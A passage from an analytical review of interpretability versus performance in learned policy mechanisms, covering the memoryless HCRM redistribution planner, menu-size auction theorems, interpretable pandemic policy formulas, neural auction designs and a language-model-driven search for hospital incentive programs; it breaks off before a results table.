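These arguments concern one-off predictions or decisions. A planner that governs people over many rounds changes the data it later receives, which makes several steps in the arguments doubtful.

The theorems of Semenova and colleagues assume independent data from one fixed distribution. A redistribution rule breaks this assumption because it changes how much people contribute, and therefore the data. The condition that similar rules have similar results may also fail. Suppose the head player in the public goods game contributes as long as he gets back at least as much as he gave. A slightly less generous rule could push his payout below that level, and the fund would lose his whole contribution. A simple rule that is almost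 identical to the best complex one could therefore produce much lower welfare.

Small errors can also accumulate. A simple policy might agree with a complex one in nearly every round of the common-pool game and still do far worse, because a single decision that lets the pool reach zero ends everyone's earnings for the remaining rounds. By contrast, if a classifier is wrong in 1% of cases, those errors don't affect the other 99%.

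The idea that many rules perform about equally well is more plausible. It requires only that the rules receive similar rewards, and it is at least consistent with the common-pool game, where the planner and the hand-built rule produced nearly the same total earnings.

The regret bounds do not carry over directly. They assume that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome, and the VC dimension is defined only for choices between two actions, whereas a planner divides a fund in continuous shares. The concern about data still applies, because the virtual players in HCRM's millions of simulated games had learned from only a few thousand sets of human data. More simulated games help the planner master the virtual players but add no information about people, and a flexible planner can fit the virtual players' errors very closely.

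People's understanding of a rule can also affect how well it works, whereas a classifier is equally accurate whether or not the people it classifies can follow it. A player who knows from the first round that her payout depends on the fraction she gives may contribute sooner than one who has to learn this from her payouts. If so, the best policy in the full class may be a readable one, in which case requiring interpretability would not reduce performance. But understanding a rule can also help people avoid its intended effect. Tacchetti and colleagues report that simulated workers in the AI Economist learned to lower their taxes by moving income between years. Rudin responds to worries about such gaming by arguing that a well-designed measure rewards only real improvement. That works for a credit score that rises when people manage their debts better, but it is hard to achieve with a tax,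 since people can lower what they owe by shifting income between years without becoming more productive.

### Auctions in which simplicity can cost almost everything

In mechanism design, simple rules for selling goods can provably earn far less than complex ones. Hart and Nisan (2013), in *Selling Multiple Correlated Goods*, study a seller with two or more goods and a single buyer. The buyer knows what each good is worth to her, and a bundle is worth the sum of its parts. The seller knows only how likely each combination of values is, and wants to maximise expected revenue.

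Any selling mechanism in this setting is equivalent to a menu. Each entry lists a price and the probability that the buyer receives each good, and she picks the entry she likes best or buys nothing. Hart and Nisan measure a mechanism's complexity by the number of entries.

More menu entries help because they let the seller charge different kinds of buyers different amounts. Suppose each buyer is equally likely to want only a painting, which they value at 10, or only a vase, which they value at 2. With one entry, the seller does best by charging 10 for the painting, which earns 5 on average because half of all buyers refuse. With two entries, the painting at 10 and the vase at 2, every buyer accepts and the average rises to 6.

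For a single good, a menu with one entry is enough to earn the maximum revenue. For two or more goods, Hart and Nisan prove that no fixed limit on the number of entries guarantees any positive fraction of the optimal revenue. For example, there are buyers from whom a menu of a million entries would earn less than 1% of what an unlimited menu would. They stress that their examples are not pathological.

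This worst-case result depends on correlation between the values of the goods, so that knowing the value of one helps predict the value of the other. If the values of two goods are independent, selling each separately at its best price guarantees at least 50% of the optimal revenue, a bound that Hart and Reny later raised to 62%. A simple mechanism that is adequate in one market can therefore be almost worthless in another.

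People also probably don't need a short menu to understand a policy. A 20% income tax has an unlimited menu, because each income has a different payment, yet anyone can state the rule and calculate what they owe. The liberal egalitarian rule also produces many different payouts from one line of arithmetic. Hart and Nisan say that a mechanism with an unlimited menu can hardly be considered simple, but that applies better to a list of prices than to a formula.

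The objective matters even more. In their model the goods are worth nothing to the seller, so a menu with one entry, which gives everything away, maximises the total welfare of buyer and seller. The enormous loss appears only when the goal is to extract revenue from people whose valuations are private. A tax planner that must raise money from people whose abilities it cannot see faces a similar problem, but a planner that only divides an existing fund may not. For the tax planner, the theorem rules out a general guarantee that simple mechanisms are close to optimal, but it does not estimate the loss in a particular case.

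### When simplicity costs both efficiency and equity

Kleinberg and Mullainathan argue in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (2019) that a rule simple enough to read can be both less efficient and less fair than a more complex one. In their model, an institution ranks applicants for a limited number of places. An applicant's merit depends on her record and not on her group, but members of a disadvantaged group less often have favourable records. A simple rule puts applicants with different records in the same category and ranks them all by the category's average merit. They prove that for every such rule there is a more complex one that is both more efficient and more favourable to the disadvantaged group.

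In another invented example, 16 people apply for 8 places on a training course. Eight have strong records and would each gain 8 from the course, while the other eight have weak records and would each gain 2. The advantaged group has six strong applicants and two weak ones, and the disadvantaged group has two strong and six weak. The table gives expected values where a lottery is involved.

| Rule | Total gain | Disadvantaged people admitted |
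|---|---|---|
| Lottery among all 16 | 40 | 4 |
| Admit the two strong disadvantaged applicants, then hold a lottery among the rest | 43.4 | 4.6 |
| Admit everyone with a strong record | 64 | 2 |
| Admit only the advantaged group | 52 | 0 |

The lottery is the simplest rule, and the rule below it is better on both measures. However, that rule treats people with equally strong records differently according to their group, which the law may forbid. The most efficient rule admits everyone with a strong record, but it halves the number of disadvantaged people admitted. A network rewarded only for total gain would learn this rule, so training may not find a better complex rule even when one is proven to exist. The designers would have to include equity in the network's reward.

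Kleinberg and Mullainathan also show that simplification creates a reason to discriminate. An official who can't see the records but knows each applicant's group could raise the total gain from 40 to 52 by excluding the disadvantaged group. Once the records are visible, group membership adds no information about what an applicant would gain, so the incentive disappears. Leaving out a relevant fact to shorten a rule could therefore make the rule less fair.

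The model assumes that an applicant's record captures her merit accurately and that she cannot change it in response to the rule. Both assumptions are questionable for taxes and redistribution, where a detailed rule based on measured income may inherit measurement errors and people may change how much they earn because of the rule.

### A measurement with public-policy data

In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) measured both accuracy and understanding on two policy problems. In the first, they used 1,044 records to predict which Portuguese students would fail, so that a school could offer them tutoring. In the second, they used 21,613 records to predict which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could inspect them. The researchers trained three types of black-box model and four types of interpretable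 model on each problem.

They also assumed that the school could tutor, and the assessors inspect, only 25% of cases. Precision among the top 25% measures what share of the cases a model flags within this limit are correct.

| Problem and measure | Best black-box model | Best interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
| Students: overall accuracy | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Students: precision in the top 25% | 0.77 | 0.77 |
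| Houses: overall accuracy | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Houses: precision in the top 25% | 0.85 | 0.78 |

The results for overall accuracy support Rudin. But among the flagged houses, the best black box was correct in about seven more cases per hundred, a difference that barely shows in overall accuracy. Accuracy among the flagged houses is more relevant to an office that can inspect only a quarter of the houses. Whether a trade-off appears can therefore depend on which measure of performance the researchers choose, even with the same data and models.

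Bell and colleagues tested understanding with 168 people working in education for the student problem and 168 working in real estate for the housing problem. Each participant used one black-box and one interpretable model, predicting what it would decide about a given student or house and identifying the feature that mattered most to its decision. On average, participants did about equally well with both kinds of model, with no significant difference on either task. They rated the interpretable models as more confusing. Many who saw a decision tree wrongly assumed that the question at the top or at the end of a branch was the most important.

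Bell and colleagues conclude that black-box models may be both the most accurate and the most explainable, but their own figures weaken the claim about accuracy. The black box they showed participants was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, rather than the XGBoost model, which had the best precision. On the housing problem, the random forest's precision was 0.78, the same as the single decision tree's. On the student problem it was 0.70, the same as that of the linear regression participants saw. The study did not test whether people could understand the XGBoost model, which had the seven-point advantage.

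The researchers also acknowledge that their second task confused some participants, who saw one student or house but had to name the most important feature for the model as a whole. The participants were potential users of the models and had nothing at stake, unlike people whose taxes or schooling depend on a model.

Participants may also have predicted the models' decisions without understanding the models. A teacher can guess that a student with many past failures is at risk, and an estate agent can guess that a large house is expensive, so common sense would often give the right answer. Common sense would be less help to a player predicting a redistribution planner's decisions, which don't correspond to a familiar outcome and may depend on what three strangers contribute.

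## What happens when the policy-making network is denied memory?

Designers can make a planner easier to predict by limiting, before training, what it can respond to. Koster and colleagues did this with the network that became HCRM. They "deliberately hampered the mechanism designer" by giving it no memory, so that people could describe the rule it learned. Their study provides good evidence on how much this restriction simplifies a learned rule, but much less on its drawbacks.

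### How the restriction works

The planner's policy was memoryless, meaning it received information about the current round only. Its twelve inputs contained no record of earlier contributions or payouts, and its network had no recurrence, so no internal values passed from one round to the next. The virtual players had recurrent memory, so their contributions in round 8 could depend on how the planner had treated them in round 2.

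The inputs did not include the round number either, although players' behaviour could reveal it. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) report in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, the preprint of the study, that most head players gave none, half or all of their coins in the first round, so such a contribution would suggest that the game had just begun. Even so, the same twelve numbers always produced the same four shares.

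The researchers also prevented the planner from favouring a position at the table. They used a graph network, which represents each player as a point and each pair of players as a link. It computes the shares in four steps:

1. For each link, one function combines the numbers of the two players.
2. For each player, another function combines her own numbers with the sum of the results from her links.
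3. A third function summarises the whole group.
4. A second pass over the links and players gives each player *i* a single score, *s*ᵢ, and the network converts the scores into shares of the fund:

share of player *i* = exp(*s*ᵢ) / [exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + exp(*s*₃) + exp(*s*₄)].

Every link goes through the same function, as does every player, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. So if two players swap endowments and contributions, they also swap shares. Koster and colleagues call this property slot equivariance, and it rules out policies such as never paying player 2.

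### How far the number of cases falls

With endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4, a memoryless policy needs one output for each of the 1,375 possible sets of contributions. A policy with full memory can produce a different output in round 10 for each of the 1,375¹⁰ possible ten-round histories. Slot equivariance reduces both numbers because it no longer matters which tail player gave which amount.

| Cases the policy can distinguish | Any policy | Slot-equivariant policy |
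|---|---|---|
| One round | 1,375 | 385 |
| Ten rounds | 2.4 × 10³¹ | 4.0 × 10³⁰ |

A person could check 385 cases in a day or two, but no computer could list all the ten-round histories. Nearly all of this reduction comes from removing memory. Slot equivariance can shrink the list of histories by a factor of six at most, because there are only six ways to order three tail players.

These numbers measure expressive power, not how hard a particular policy is to follow. A rule that pays players in proportion to the average fraction they have given so far is easy to understand, even though it uses the entire history. Removing memory guarantees in advance that a description of one round will cover the whole game, whatever the planner learns. With memory, the researchers would have to hope that training produced a short rule and then find a way to extract it.

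The guarantee also depends on the small size of the group. If 50 people each chose between 0 and 10 coins, a single round would have about 10⁵² possible sets of contributions, far more than there are across ten rounds of the four-player game. Even if all 50 had the same endowment and the policy treated them alike, about 75 billion cases would remain. A tax planner for a whole country could therefore be far too complicated to chart, even without memory.

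### What the beach plots show and leave out

To draw a beach plot, Koster and colleagues fed the planner every possible combination of contributions. One axis shows the fraction of their endowment that the head player gave, and the other shows the same for the tail players. Warmer colours mean a larger share for the head player. Since the planner has no memory, one surface applies to all ten rounds. A planner with memory could need 1,375 surfaces for the second round, one for each possible first round, and about 1.9 million for the third.

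A complete chart would need four axes for contributions, so the researchers averaged over the three tail players. With endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4, this leaves at most 143 distinct points on the surface. The point where tail players give 2 coins on average represents 19 combinations, including (2, 2, 2) and (4, 2, 0). Slot equivariance guarantees the tail players equal payouts in the first case, but the planner may pay them very differently in the second, and both cases contribute to the same average.

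This omission matters most to the tail players. In the worked example, the third tail player gave 2 coins while the other two gave 4 each. She could use the plot to estimate the head player's share and subtract it from the fund to find what the three tail players received together, but she could not work out from the plot how much of that was hers. The preprint also plots what head and tail players have at the end of a round, but again with a single axis for all three tail players.

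Each set of endowments also needs its own surface, and the study tested five sets. The planner trained on eight, each with one head player who had 10 coins and three tail players with equal endowments. The plots don't show how it would treat four people with 10, 8, 5 and 3 coins. Some pilot games used those endowments, so the virtual players had learned from such groups, but the planner never trained on them.

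Koster and colleagues seem to have become more cautious about how simple the result is. In the preprint, they call HCRM similar in complexity to the hand-made rules, but in the published article they call it more complex, though still simple enough to put into words.

### From the plots to a sentence

HCRM pays players roughly in proportion to the fraction of their endowment that they give, but returns almost nothing to anyone who gives less than about half. The proportional part resembles the liberal egalitarian rule, while the threshold punishes free riders, who keep their own coins and benefit from other people's contributions. The preprint supports this threshold with a plot of games that people played, in which each point is one head player or the average of three tail players.

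The sentence cannot be literally true in every case. If four players each have 10 coins and give 2, the fund grows from 8 coins to 12.8. Identical players must receive identical shares, and the shares must add up to 1, so each player receives 3.2 coins. That is 1.6 times her contribution, even though she gave only a fifth of her endowment. The threshold must therefore depend on what the other players do. This is consistent with the preprint's remark that HCRM gives head and tail players a strong incentive to compete to contribute more.

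The sentence also doesn't settle the worked example, in which the head player and the third tail player each gave exactly half. Depending on the exact cutoff for "about half", the third tail player might receive almost nothing or close to the 4 coins she would get under the liberal egalitarian rule. For a player deciding whether to give a second coin, that cutoff is the most important part of the rule.

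Neither the article nor the preprint reports how closely the sentence reproduces the network's payouts, and nobody played under a hand-written version of it. An official who copied the sentence into a regulation would be adopting a slightly different rule from the network's, which is the one people voted for.

Koster and colleagues also interpret the threshold as a sign that training in effect discovered that people facing a social dilemma prefer rules that let them sanction free riders. The votes are consistent with this, but HCRM differed from its rivals in several ways. For example, it paid generous players more than their proportional share when endowments were equal. A vote between the liberal egalitarian rule with and without a threshold would have isolated the threshold's effect.

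### How people voted

Groups differed in whether they played under HCRM or its rival first. A referee's chance of governing the final rounds equalled its share of the group's four votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference.

| Rival | Votes for HCRM | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 513 of 776 | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 450 of 740 | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 951 of 1,744 | 54.5% |
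| Planner trained on rational players | 421 of 736 | 57.2% |

The total for the liberal egalitarian rule may be wrong. The preprint's vote counts by endowment add up to 951 of 1,768, or 53.8%. If the total is 1,768, the players in these four comparisons and the 756 in the first experiment, which compared the hand-made rules, add up to the 4,776 participants that Koster and colleagues report. HCRM wins with either total, but by a slightly smaller margin with 1,768.

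The breakdown also shows where HCRM's support came from. In the table below, the head player always has 10 coins.

| Each tail player's endowment | People's votes against liberal egalitarian | Virtual players' votes against liberal egalitarian | People's votes against rational-player planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43.5% | 51.3% | 55.4% |
| 4 | 51.8% | 51.0% | 51.4% |
| 6 | 58.2% | 51.6% | 66.7% |
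| 8 | 51.1% | 51.5% | 64.5% |
| 10 | 64.5% | 51.9% | 47.9% |

Most of HCRM's lead over the liberal egalitarian rule came from the groups with equal endowments. Across the four unequal conditions, HCRM won 711 of 1,396 votes, or 50.9%. The liberal egalitarian rule, a one-line formula, was therefore about as popular as the trained network when some players started with more than others, which is the situation that makes redistribution controversial.

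Even the result for equal endowments is somewhat noisy. When everyone has 10 coins, the libertarian and liberal egalitarian formulas give identical payouts, so both comparisons tested HCRM against the same alternative. It won 59.9% of the votes in one and 64.5% in the other.

The virtual players correctly predicted that HCRM would win overall, but not how much its support would vary across conditions. They gave it a lead of two to four percentage points over the liberal egalitarian rule in every condition, while people's support for HCRM varied by 21 points. By the measure the planner was trained to maximise, it did only slightly better with thousands of weights than a formula with two settings.

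### Did players find the rule more transparent?

Koster and colleagues name two advantages of a more interpretable mechanism. The first is that it made the planner more transparent to the players. Their evidence comes from seven questions that players answered after voting. One asked which referee would be "more transparent or predictable", and players favoured HCRM over both the rational-player planner and the equal split.

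The lack of memory cannot explain either preference, because none of the votes in the table above compared a planner with memory to one without. The rational-player planner had the same design as HCRM and differed only in the simulated players it trained on, so it had no memory either. The equal split and the other two hand-made rules don't use history.

Simplicity doesn't explain the players' judgments any better. All the players had spent ten tutorial rounds under an equal split before they met either referee. When the equal split returned as a referee, the screen showed the same payouts before and after its turn, so players could see that it changed nothing. Even so, more players called HCRM transparent or predictable than said the same of the equal split.

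Some players may have been giving credit to the referee they liked. In the preprint, Koster and colleagues report that answers to every question except one about leniency predicted how people voted. The best predictor by far was which referee the player expected to be better for her individually. Someone who had earned more under referee B may have ticked B for most questions. The wording also combines two separate properties, since a player may learn to predict her payouts without knowing how the referee calculates them.

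The rational-player planner was trained with simulated players who knew the redistribution rule exactly and adjusted their contributions in whichever direction raised their earnings, whereas the human players had to work the rule out from experience. The planner may have done worse with people because they do not simply maximise earnings, or partly because they did not know the rule it was applying. The study cannot separate these explanations.

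A more direct test of transparency would show players a new set of contributions and ask them what the referee would pay. Comparing players who had read the rule with players who had only experienced it would also reveal whether the lack of memory helped anyone besides the researchers. As Koster and colleagues point out, though, people may react to how researchers choose to describe the rule as well as to the rule itself.

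### Privacy and equal treatment

The second advantage is privacy, because the planner cannot track a player's history. Koster and colleagues add that its inputs describe the distribution of contributions rather than each individual's contribution.

This second point is weaker than it sounds, because the planner still receives each person's contribution in the current round, and slot equivariance only makes the order of the players irrelevant. With endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4, the head player's endowment identifies him in every round. The people who run the planner can also keep records even though it has no memory. Koster and colleagues logged every contribution for their analysis and later released the data, though they did not collect participants' names or other identifiers.

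The restriction still has some value for privacy, because the rule requires less information. If a tax depends only on this year's income, the tax office does not need files from earlier years to calculate it. The office might still want them to detect fraud, but it would have to justify keeping them on that ground.

In the preprint, Koster and colleagues also argue that the planner applies "a general standard to everyone", because payouts do not depend on a player's identity or history. Slot equivariance does guarantee that two players with the same endowment and contribution receive the same payout in a round, but it does not protect players whose endowments differ. The rational-player planner had the same architecture, and it learned to neglect the head player, whoever had 10 coins.

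A general standard can take the past into account. A law that sets a higher fine for a second offence applies to everyone, and two people with the same record face the same fine. Whether fairness requires a rule to disregard people's records or to consider them is a moral question, and the decision to use a network without memory settled it before training began.

### The human referees could remember

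One experiment compared HCRM with human referees, who had memory. Koster and colleagues recruited 61 former players as referees and paid them £2 for every vote they won. Each referee trained for about an hour, which included playing three ten-round games with virtual players and learning after each game how many votes they had received. The referees then divided the fund for 244 new players, in groups with endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4. These players also played a game under HCRM, which won 62.4% of the votes.

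To keep speed from deciding the result, the researchers delayed HCRM's decisions by times drawn from a pilot with human referees. HCRM took about 40 seconds on average and the human referees about 33. The players did not know which referee was human, and Koster and colleagues concede that some might have preferred the human if they had known.

They find the result especially interesting because the referees could reward or punish players for what they did in earlier rounds, while HCRM could not. But memory was only one of many differences. HCRM had trained on millions of simulated games and each referee had trained on three games, although the referees also had a lifetime of experience with fair and unfair treatment. HCRM was also a single fixed rule, whereas each of the 61 referees could follow a different rule and change it from round to round.

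Koster and colleagues found two faults in the referees' decisions, and both have little to do with memory. The referees were more reluctant than HCRM to give the head player a low payout, and they gave tail players too little credit for contributing generously from small endowments. They could have corrected both by looking only at the current round. HCRM won only 51.8% of the votes against the liberal egalitarian formula with these endowments, so the formula might well have beaten the referees too, but nobody tested this. The experiment suggests that a consistent rule can be more popular than improvised judgement, but it does not show that memory is useless.

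### The comparison that is missing

Neither the article nor the preprint reports a planner with memory, so how much the restriction reduces performance is unknown. Tacchetti and colleagues write that researchers need to identify which problems warrant more complex models. For this game, Koster and colleagues could have trained a second planner, this one with memory, on the same virtual players and let people vote between the two.

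Removing memory could be expected to worsen the planner's performance somewhat. With the virtual players, the best planner with memory would do at least as well as the best one without it, since it could always ignore the past. It could do better if the past held useful information that the current round did not reveal, which was probably true in this game. Two groups can make identical contributions in round 5 after very different treatment in rounds 1 to 4, and the virtual players' next contributions may depend on that treatment. The planner without memory also had no reliable way to recognise the last round, when payouts can no longer influence contributions. A planner that counted rounds could stop rewarding effort then and divide the last fund purely to win votes.

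Other features of the game suggest that the loss was small. The planner sees what each player gives before it divides the fund, so it can reward or punish a contribution immediately and has no need to remember it. Endowments never change, so the planner can learn as much about a player's resources from the current round as from her past. Memory would also have given the planner more opportunities to exploit errors in the virtual players, which might not have helped it with real people.

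### What a memoryless rule cannot do

A memoryless planner cannot learn some policies, however long it trains. If the head player gives 5 coins in the last round and each tail player gives 4, his payout is the same whether he gave all 10 coins or nothing in each of the previous nine rounds. The planner therefore cannot give a warning before it imposes a penalty, penalize a tenth lapse more than a first, reward a long record of generosity, or compensate a player for a round in which it paid her too little.

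Many real institutions depend on such distinctions. Courts punish repeat offenders more severely, and pensions reflect decades of contributions. Unemployment insurance in many countries pays people who worked and contributed before they lost their jobs. A rule based only on this month's figures could not distinguish them from people who had never contributed, because neither group has any earnings now.

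Designers could restore part of what is lost, without giving the network its own memory, by adding a single summary of the past to the inputs, such as the average fraction each player has given so far. The same inputs would still always produce the same shares, and people could see exactly which facts about their past counted. However, the chart would need an extra axis for every player, and someone would have to keep the records, which would weaken the privacy argument.

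The past matters more in the common-pool game, where Koster, Pîslar and colleagues did give their planner a memory. An excluded player has nothing to return, so her behaviour in that round contains no evidence about whether she deserves another offer.

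## Which forms of policy are readable from the start, and what have they cost?

A planner without memory responds to fewer facts, but it can still combine them in any way its weights allow. Koster and colleagues therefore had to translate HCRM into words after training, and the translation was only approximate. Other researchers restrict the form of the policy itself by having a computer search only among formulas, price lists, programs or tax schedules, so that people can read whatever it finds.

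### A formula for pandemic restrictions

*Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2021) applied the AI Economist framework to a simulated COVID-19 pandemic in the United States. Simulated governors for the 50 states and Washington, D.C., each chose one of ten levels of strictness for their restrictions. A simulated federal government chose a subsidy of up to about $55 per person per day. Each governor and the federal government tried to maximise a weighted sum of a health index, which fell with each death, and an economic index, which rose with output.

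The earlier tax experiments with this framework used deep networks. Here, each policy was a log-linear formula. The probability that state *i* chooses level *j* is

*P*(*j*) = exp(*b*ᵢⱼ + Σₖ *W*ₖⱼ *o*ₖ) / *Z*.

The inputs *o*ₖ include the infected share of the population and the unemployment rate. *W*ₖⱼ is the weight of input *k* for level *j*, *b*ᵢⱼ is the state's baseline preference for that level, and *Z* makes the ten probabilities add up to 1. All states share the weights and differ only in their baselines.

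A single weight means nothing by itself, because adding 5 to an input's weights for all ten levels would leave every probability unchanged. Only the differences between levels matter:

ln [*P*(8) / *P*(3)] = (*b*ᵢ₈ − *b*ᵢ₃) + Σₖ (*W*ₖ₈ − *W*ₖ₃) *o*ₖ.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the vaccinated share has a weight of −3 for level 8 and +1 for level 3. If that share rises by 20 percentage points, the right-hand side changes by 0.2 × (−3 − 1) = −0.8. This multiplies the odds of level 8 over level 3 by exp(−0.8), or about 0.45, so odds of 2 to 1 become 0.9 to 1.

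That calculation holds the other inputs constant, which is impossible in the simulator. Everyone in it is susceptible, infected, recovered or vaccinated, and only susceptible people get vaccines, so a rise of 20 points in the vaccinated share means 20 points fewer susceptible people. If the susceptible share has weights of +2 for level 8 and −1 for level 3, the total change is −1.4, and the odds fall to about 0.5 to 1. Looking up only the weight for vaccination would underestimate how much a vaccination campaign changes the odds.

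Some weights cannot be interpreted separately. The simulator counts people who died among the recoveries and sets deaths at exactly 2% of that total. If both inputs enter as shares of the population, a weight of −1 on recoveries and 0 on deaths gives the same policy as 0 on recoveries and −50 on deaths. Training could produce either pair, and a reader would draw opposite conclusions about whether the policy responds to recoveries or deaths.

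Trott and colleagues warn against over-interpreting explanations, especially when a policy has many inputs or actions or is a deep network. They note that a plausible explanation may fail in new conditions. The weights they plot are averages over ten training runs, so the plot describes a typical policy, which may not match any that the simulator ran.

Even so, the plot was useful. It shows stricter restrictions when more people are susceptible or infected, and milder ones when more have recovered or been vaccinated. It also shows a strong shift towards milder restrictions as time passes, whatever the state of the epidemic. Trott and colleagues suggest that a practitioner might reduce the policy's reliance on elapsed time. A policy that loosens restrictions as time passes could do harm in a slower epidemic, and a person can find that fault here by looking at one column of weights.

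The formula cannot express some sensible rules, such as "tighten when infections rise, unless most people are already immune", because its terms are added together. One more percentage point of infections multiplies the odds of strict over mild restrictions by the same factor whether 5% or 80% of people have had a vaccine. The formula also gives only the chance of each restriction level. A shop owner might get more use from a separate limit that the researchers imposed, which required a state to keep any new level for at least 28 days.

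### What the formula achieved

In the simulator, the learned policies raised federal welfare by 4.7% compared with the policies US governments actually followed, and 33 of the 51 states did better. Restrictions started stricter and loosened sooner, which reduced deaths but raised average unemployment. The federal formula paid out about $35 billion in subsidies, compared with $630 billion in reality.

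Trott and colleagues did not train a deep network on the same problem, so their results do not show how much more a less restricted policy would have gained than the interpretable one.

The 4.7% figure probably overstates even the improvement on history. The simulator drew on data from all of 2020, which no governor had that March. When Trott and colleagues checked the simulator against data from 2021, it accounted for 54% of the variation in unemployment and only 35% of the variation in deaths. They call the work a proof of concept and do not endorse using its policies.

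The choice of objective strongly affected the subsidies. When the researchers made the federal government weigh health four times as heavily relative to the economy, average subsidies rose from $35 billion to $4.4 trillion. A citizen who asked why she received so little would learn more from the weight on health than from any coefficient in the formula.

Trott and colleagues also tested the policies in simulators with deliberate errors. They made infections respond up to 15% more or less strongly to restrictions, and unemployment up to 50% more or less strongly. The learned policies kept their advantage over the historical ones in most combinations but lost it when both responses differed strongly from those in training. The comparison favoured the learned policies because they could react to the altered conditions, while the historical ones stayed fixed. It also does not show whether a simple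 formula tolerates such errors better than a deep network.

### Auctions run by general networks

Researchers have trained both general networks and readable price lists to decide the outcomes of auctions. In a sealed-bid auction, bidders report what the goods are worth to them, and a rule decides who gets what and how much each bidder pays. The auction is strategy-proof if no bidder can gain by misreporting. Bidders then need less explanation, because "report your true value" is sufficient advice.

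*Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (2022) describes RegretNet, a design by Dütting and colleagues that uses one network to allocate the goods and another to set the payments. The structure of these networks prevents some errors, such as selling the same good twice, but it does not prevent the auction from rewarding bidders who lie. According to *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (2026), only a penalty during training discourages such rewards.

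The penalty depends on regret, which is the most a bidder could gain by misreporting her value. Suppose a painting is worth 10 to a bidder, her only rival bids 6, and the winner pays her own bid. If she bids 10 she gains nothing, but if she bids just over 6 she gains almost 4, so her regret is about 4. If the winner paid the rival's bid instead, she would gain 4 by bidding 10 and could not gain more with any other bid, so her regret would be zero.

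RegretNet's training balances revenue against the average regret over many simulated bidders. *ProportionNet* (2020) points out that the auction is strategy-proof only if the expected regret is exactly zero. An average of 0.01 could mean that every bidder would gain 0.01 by lying, or that one bidder in a thousand would gain 10, so a bidder cannot tell from the average how much she would gain.

A general network can sometimes meet the stricter standard. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026) reports RegretNet auctions that a solver verified as fully strategy-proof. Verification took 21 to 100 minutes for auctions with five bidders. Revenue was disappointing with three or more bidders, perhaps because the networks needed more training. Verification makes the advice to bid truthfully reliable, but it does not explain to bidders why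 they lost or why they paid what they did. Researchers seldom look for such an explanation. According to *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* (2026), they generally judge learned auctions by their economic results.

### Menus of priced options

The alternative is to train a network to output a menu. Suppose a buyer's values for a painting and a vase are independent, and each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. The seller offers either good for 67 or both for 86. A buyer who values the painting at 70 and the vase at 30 would gain 3 from buying the painting alone and 14 from buying both, so she buys both.

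The bidder can see every alternative and what it would have cost her. She can also see that lying is pointless, because a false report leaves the prices unchanged and can only get her an option she likes less. *PreferenceNet* (2021) notes that, for a single bidder, designers can build networks that produce only strategy-proof mechanisms.

A short menu can also earn good revenue. For this buyer, the three-option menu above earns 54.9 on average. Selling the goods separately at their best price of 50 each earns 50 in total, and selling them only as a pair for 82 earns 54.4. The menu-size theorems rule out any general guarantee that a short menu will earn good revenue.

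With several bidders, each needs her own menu, whose prices may depend on the other bids but not on hers. These menus can clash. For example, if two bidders value a single painting at 10 and 8, and their menus offer it for 7 and 7.5, both would choose it. *GemNet* (2024) uses a penalty during training to discourage clashes, and a separate procedure after training to adjust the prices until no clash remains for any possible set of bids. In the example, this procedure could raise the second bidder's price above 8. The resulting auction is exactly strategy-proof, and *GemNet* presents the menus as a way to make the structure of good auctions easier to understand.

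A menu explains a bidder's choice but not her prices. In *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026), a separate network for each bidder calculates her prices from the other bidders' values. In most cases, these networks improved quickly and then kept oscillating, so the exact prices may depend partly on when training stopped. If a bidder asked why her rival had a better offer, the explanation would involve thousands of multiplications, as it would for a player under HCRM. A full answer would also reveal other people's bids. In the simplest auction of this type, for example, the price is the highest rival bid.

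The cost in revenue is hard to isolate. *A Scalable Neural Network for DSIC Affine Maximizer Auction Design* (2023) presents AMenuNet, which writes a list of complete allocations, each stating who would get which goods. It also sets a weight *w*ᵢ for each bidder and a bonus *λ*(*a*) for each allocation *a*. The auction picks the allocation with the highest value of

Σᵢ *w*ᵢ *v*ᵢ(*a*) + *λ*(*a*),

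where *v*ᵢ(*a*) is what the allocation is worth to bidder *i*. AMenuNet earned more than the standard auction that simply maximises the total value to bidders. The paper concedes that RegretNet and a related network, CITransNet, may achieve higher revenue.

Some of that extra revenue may not be real. RegretNet's training measures revenue as if everyone bids honestly, but its auctions may let bidders gain by lying. Bidders who found a profitable lie would usually use it to pay less. A fair comparison would let bidders search for such lies in both auctions and then measure the seller's revenue.

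### Programs for a hospital

A program can contain conditions, such as "if waiting times are long", that a log-linear formula cannot. In *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) searched for programs that a hospital administrator could use to set bonuses, capacity and performance targets. They excluded neural networks because regulators would need to be able to check every line.

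Their simulator includes staff who respond to incentives. Staff can up-code, which means reporting a patient as sicker than she is in order to collect a higher payment. They can also turn patients away, delay them or change how much effort they spend on them. The search worked as follows:

1. The researchers supplied nine starting programs, including one that favoured profit and one that favoured quality of care.
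2. A language model, the type of network behind chatbots, edited a program. It could change the expressions for a fixed set of approved quantities, but could not add new measurements or alter the simulator.
3. Software checked that the edited program obeyed these limits.
4. The simulator ran the hospital under the program and scored it. The score rewarded the chosen objective and subtracted penalties for harms such as up-coding and unsafe waiting, and for results that varied widely between runs.
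5. The system kept promising programs and repeated the process 200 times. The researchers then tested the best one on new simulated runs.

Parts of the resulting programs are easy to follow. In the program the search found for a mix of funds and reputation, the incentive for quality of care has a strength of 0.35, which rises to 0.55 if average waiting exceeds 4 periods or the rejection rate exceeds 15%. The bonus pool starts at 1.45 and grows by 0.012 for each unit of profit in the last period. It gains 0.25 if waiting exceeds 1.8 or rejections exceed 6%, loses 0.55 after a loss, and always stays between 0.75 and 4.25. A reader can work out that after a profit of 50 and an average wait of 1.9, the pool is 1.45 + 0.6 + 0.25 = 2.3.

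The table shows how this program compared with the profit-oriented starting program and with the best of the nine.

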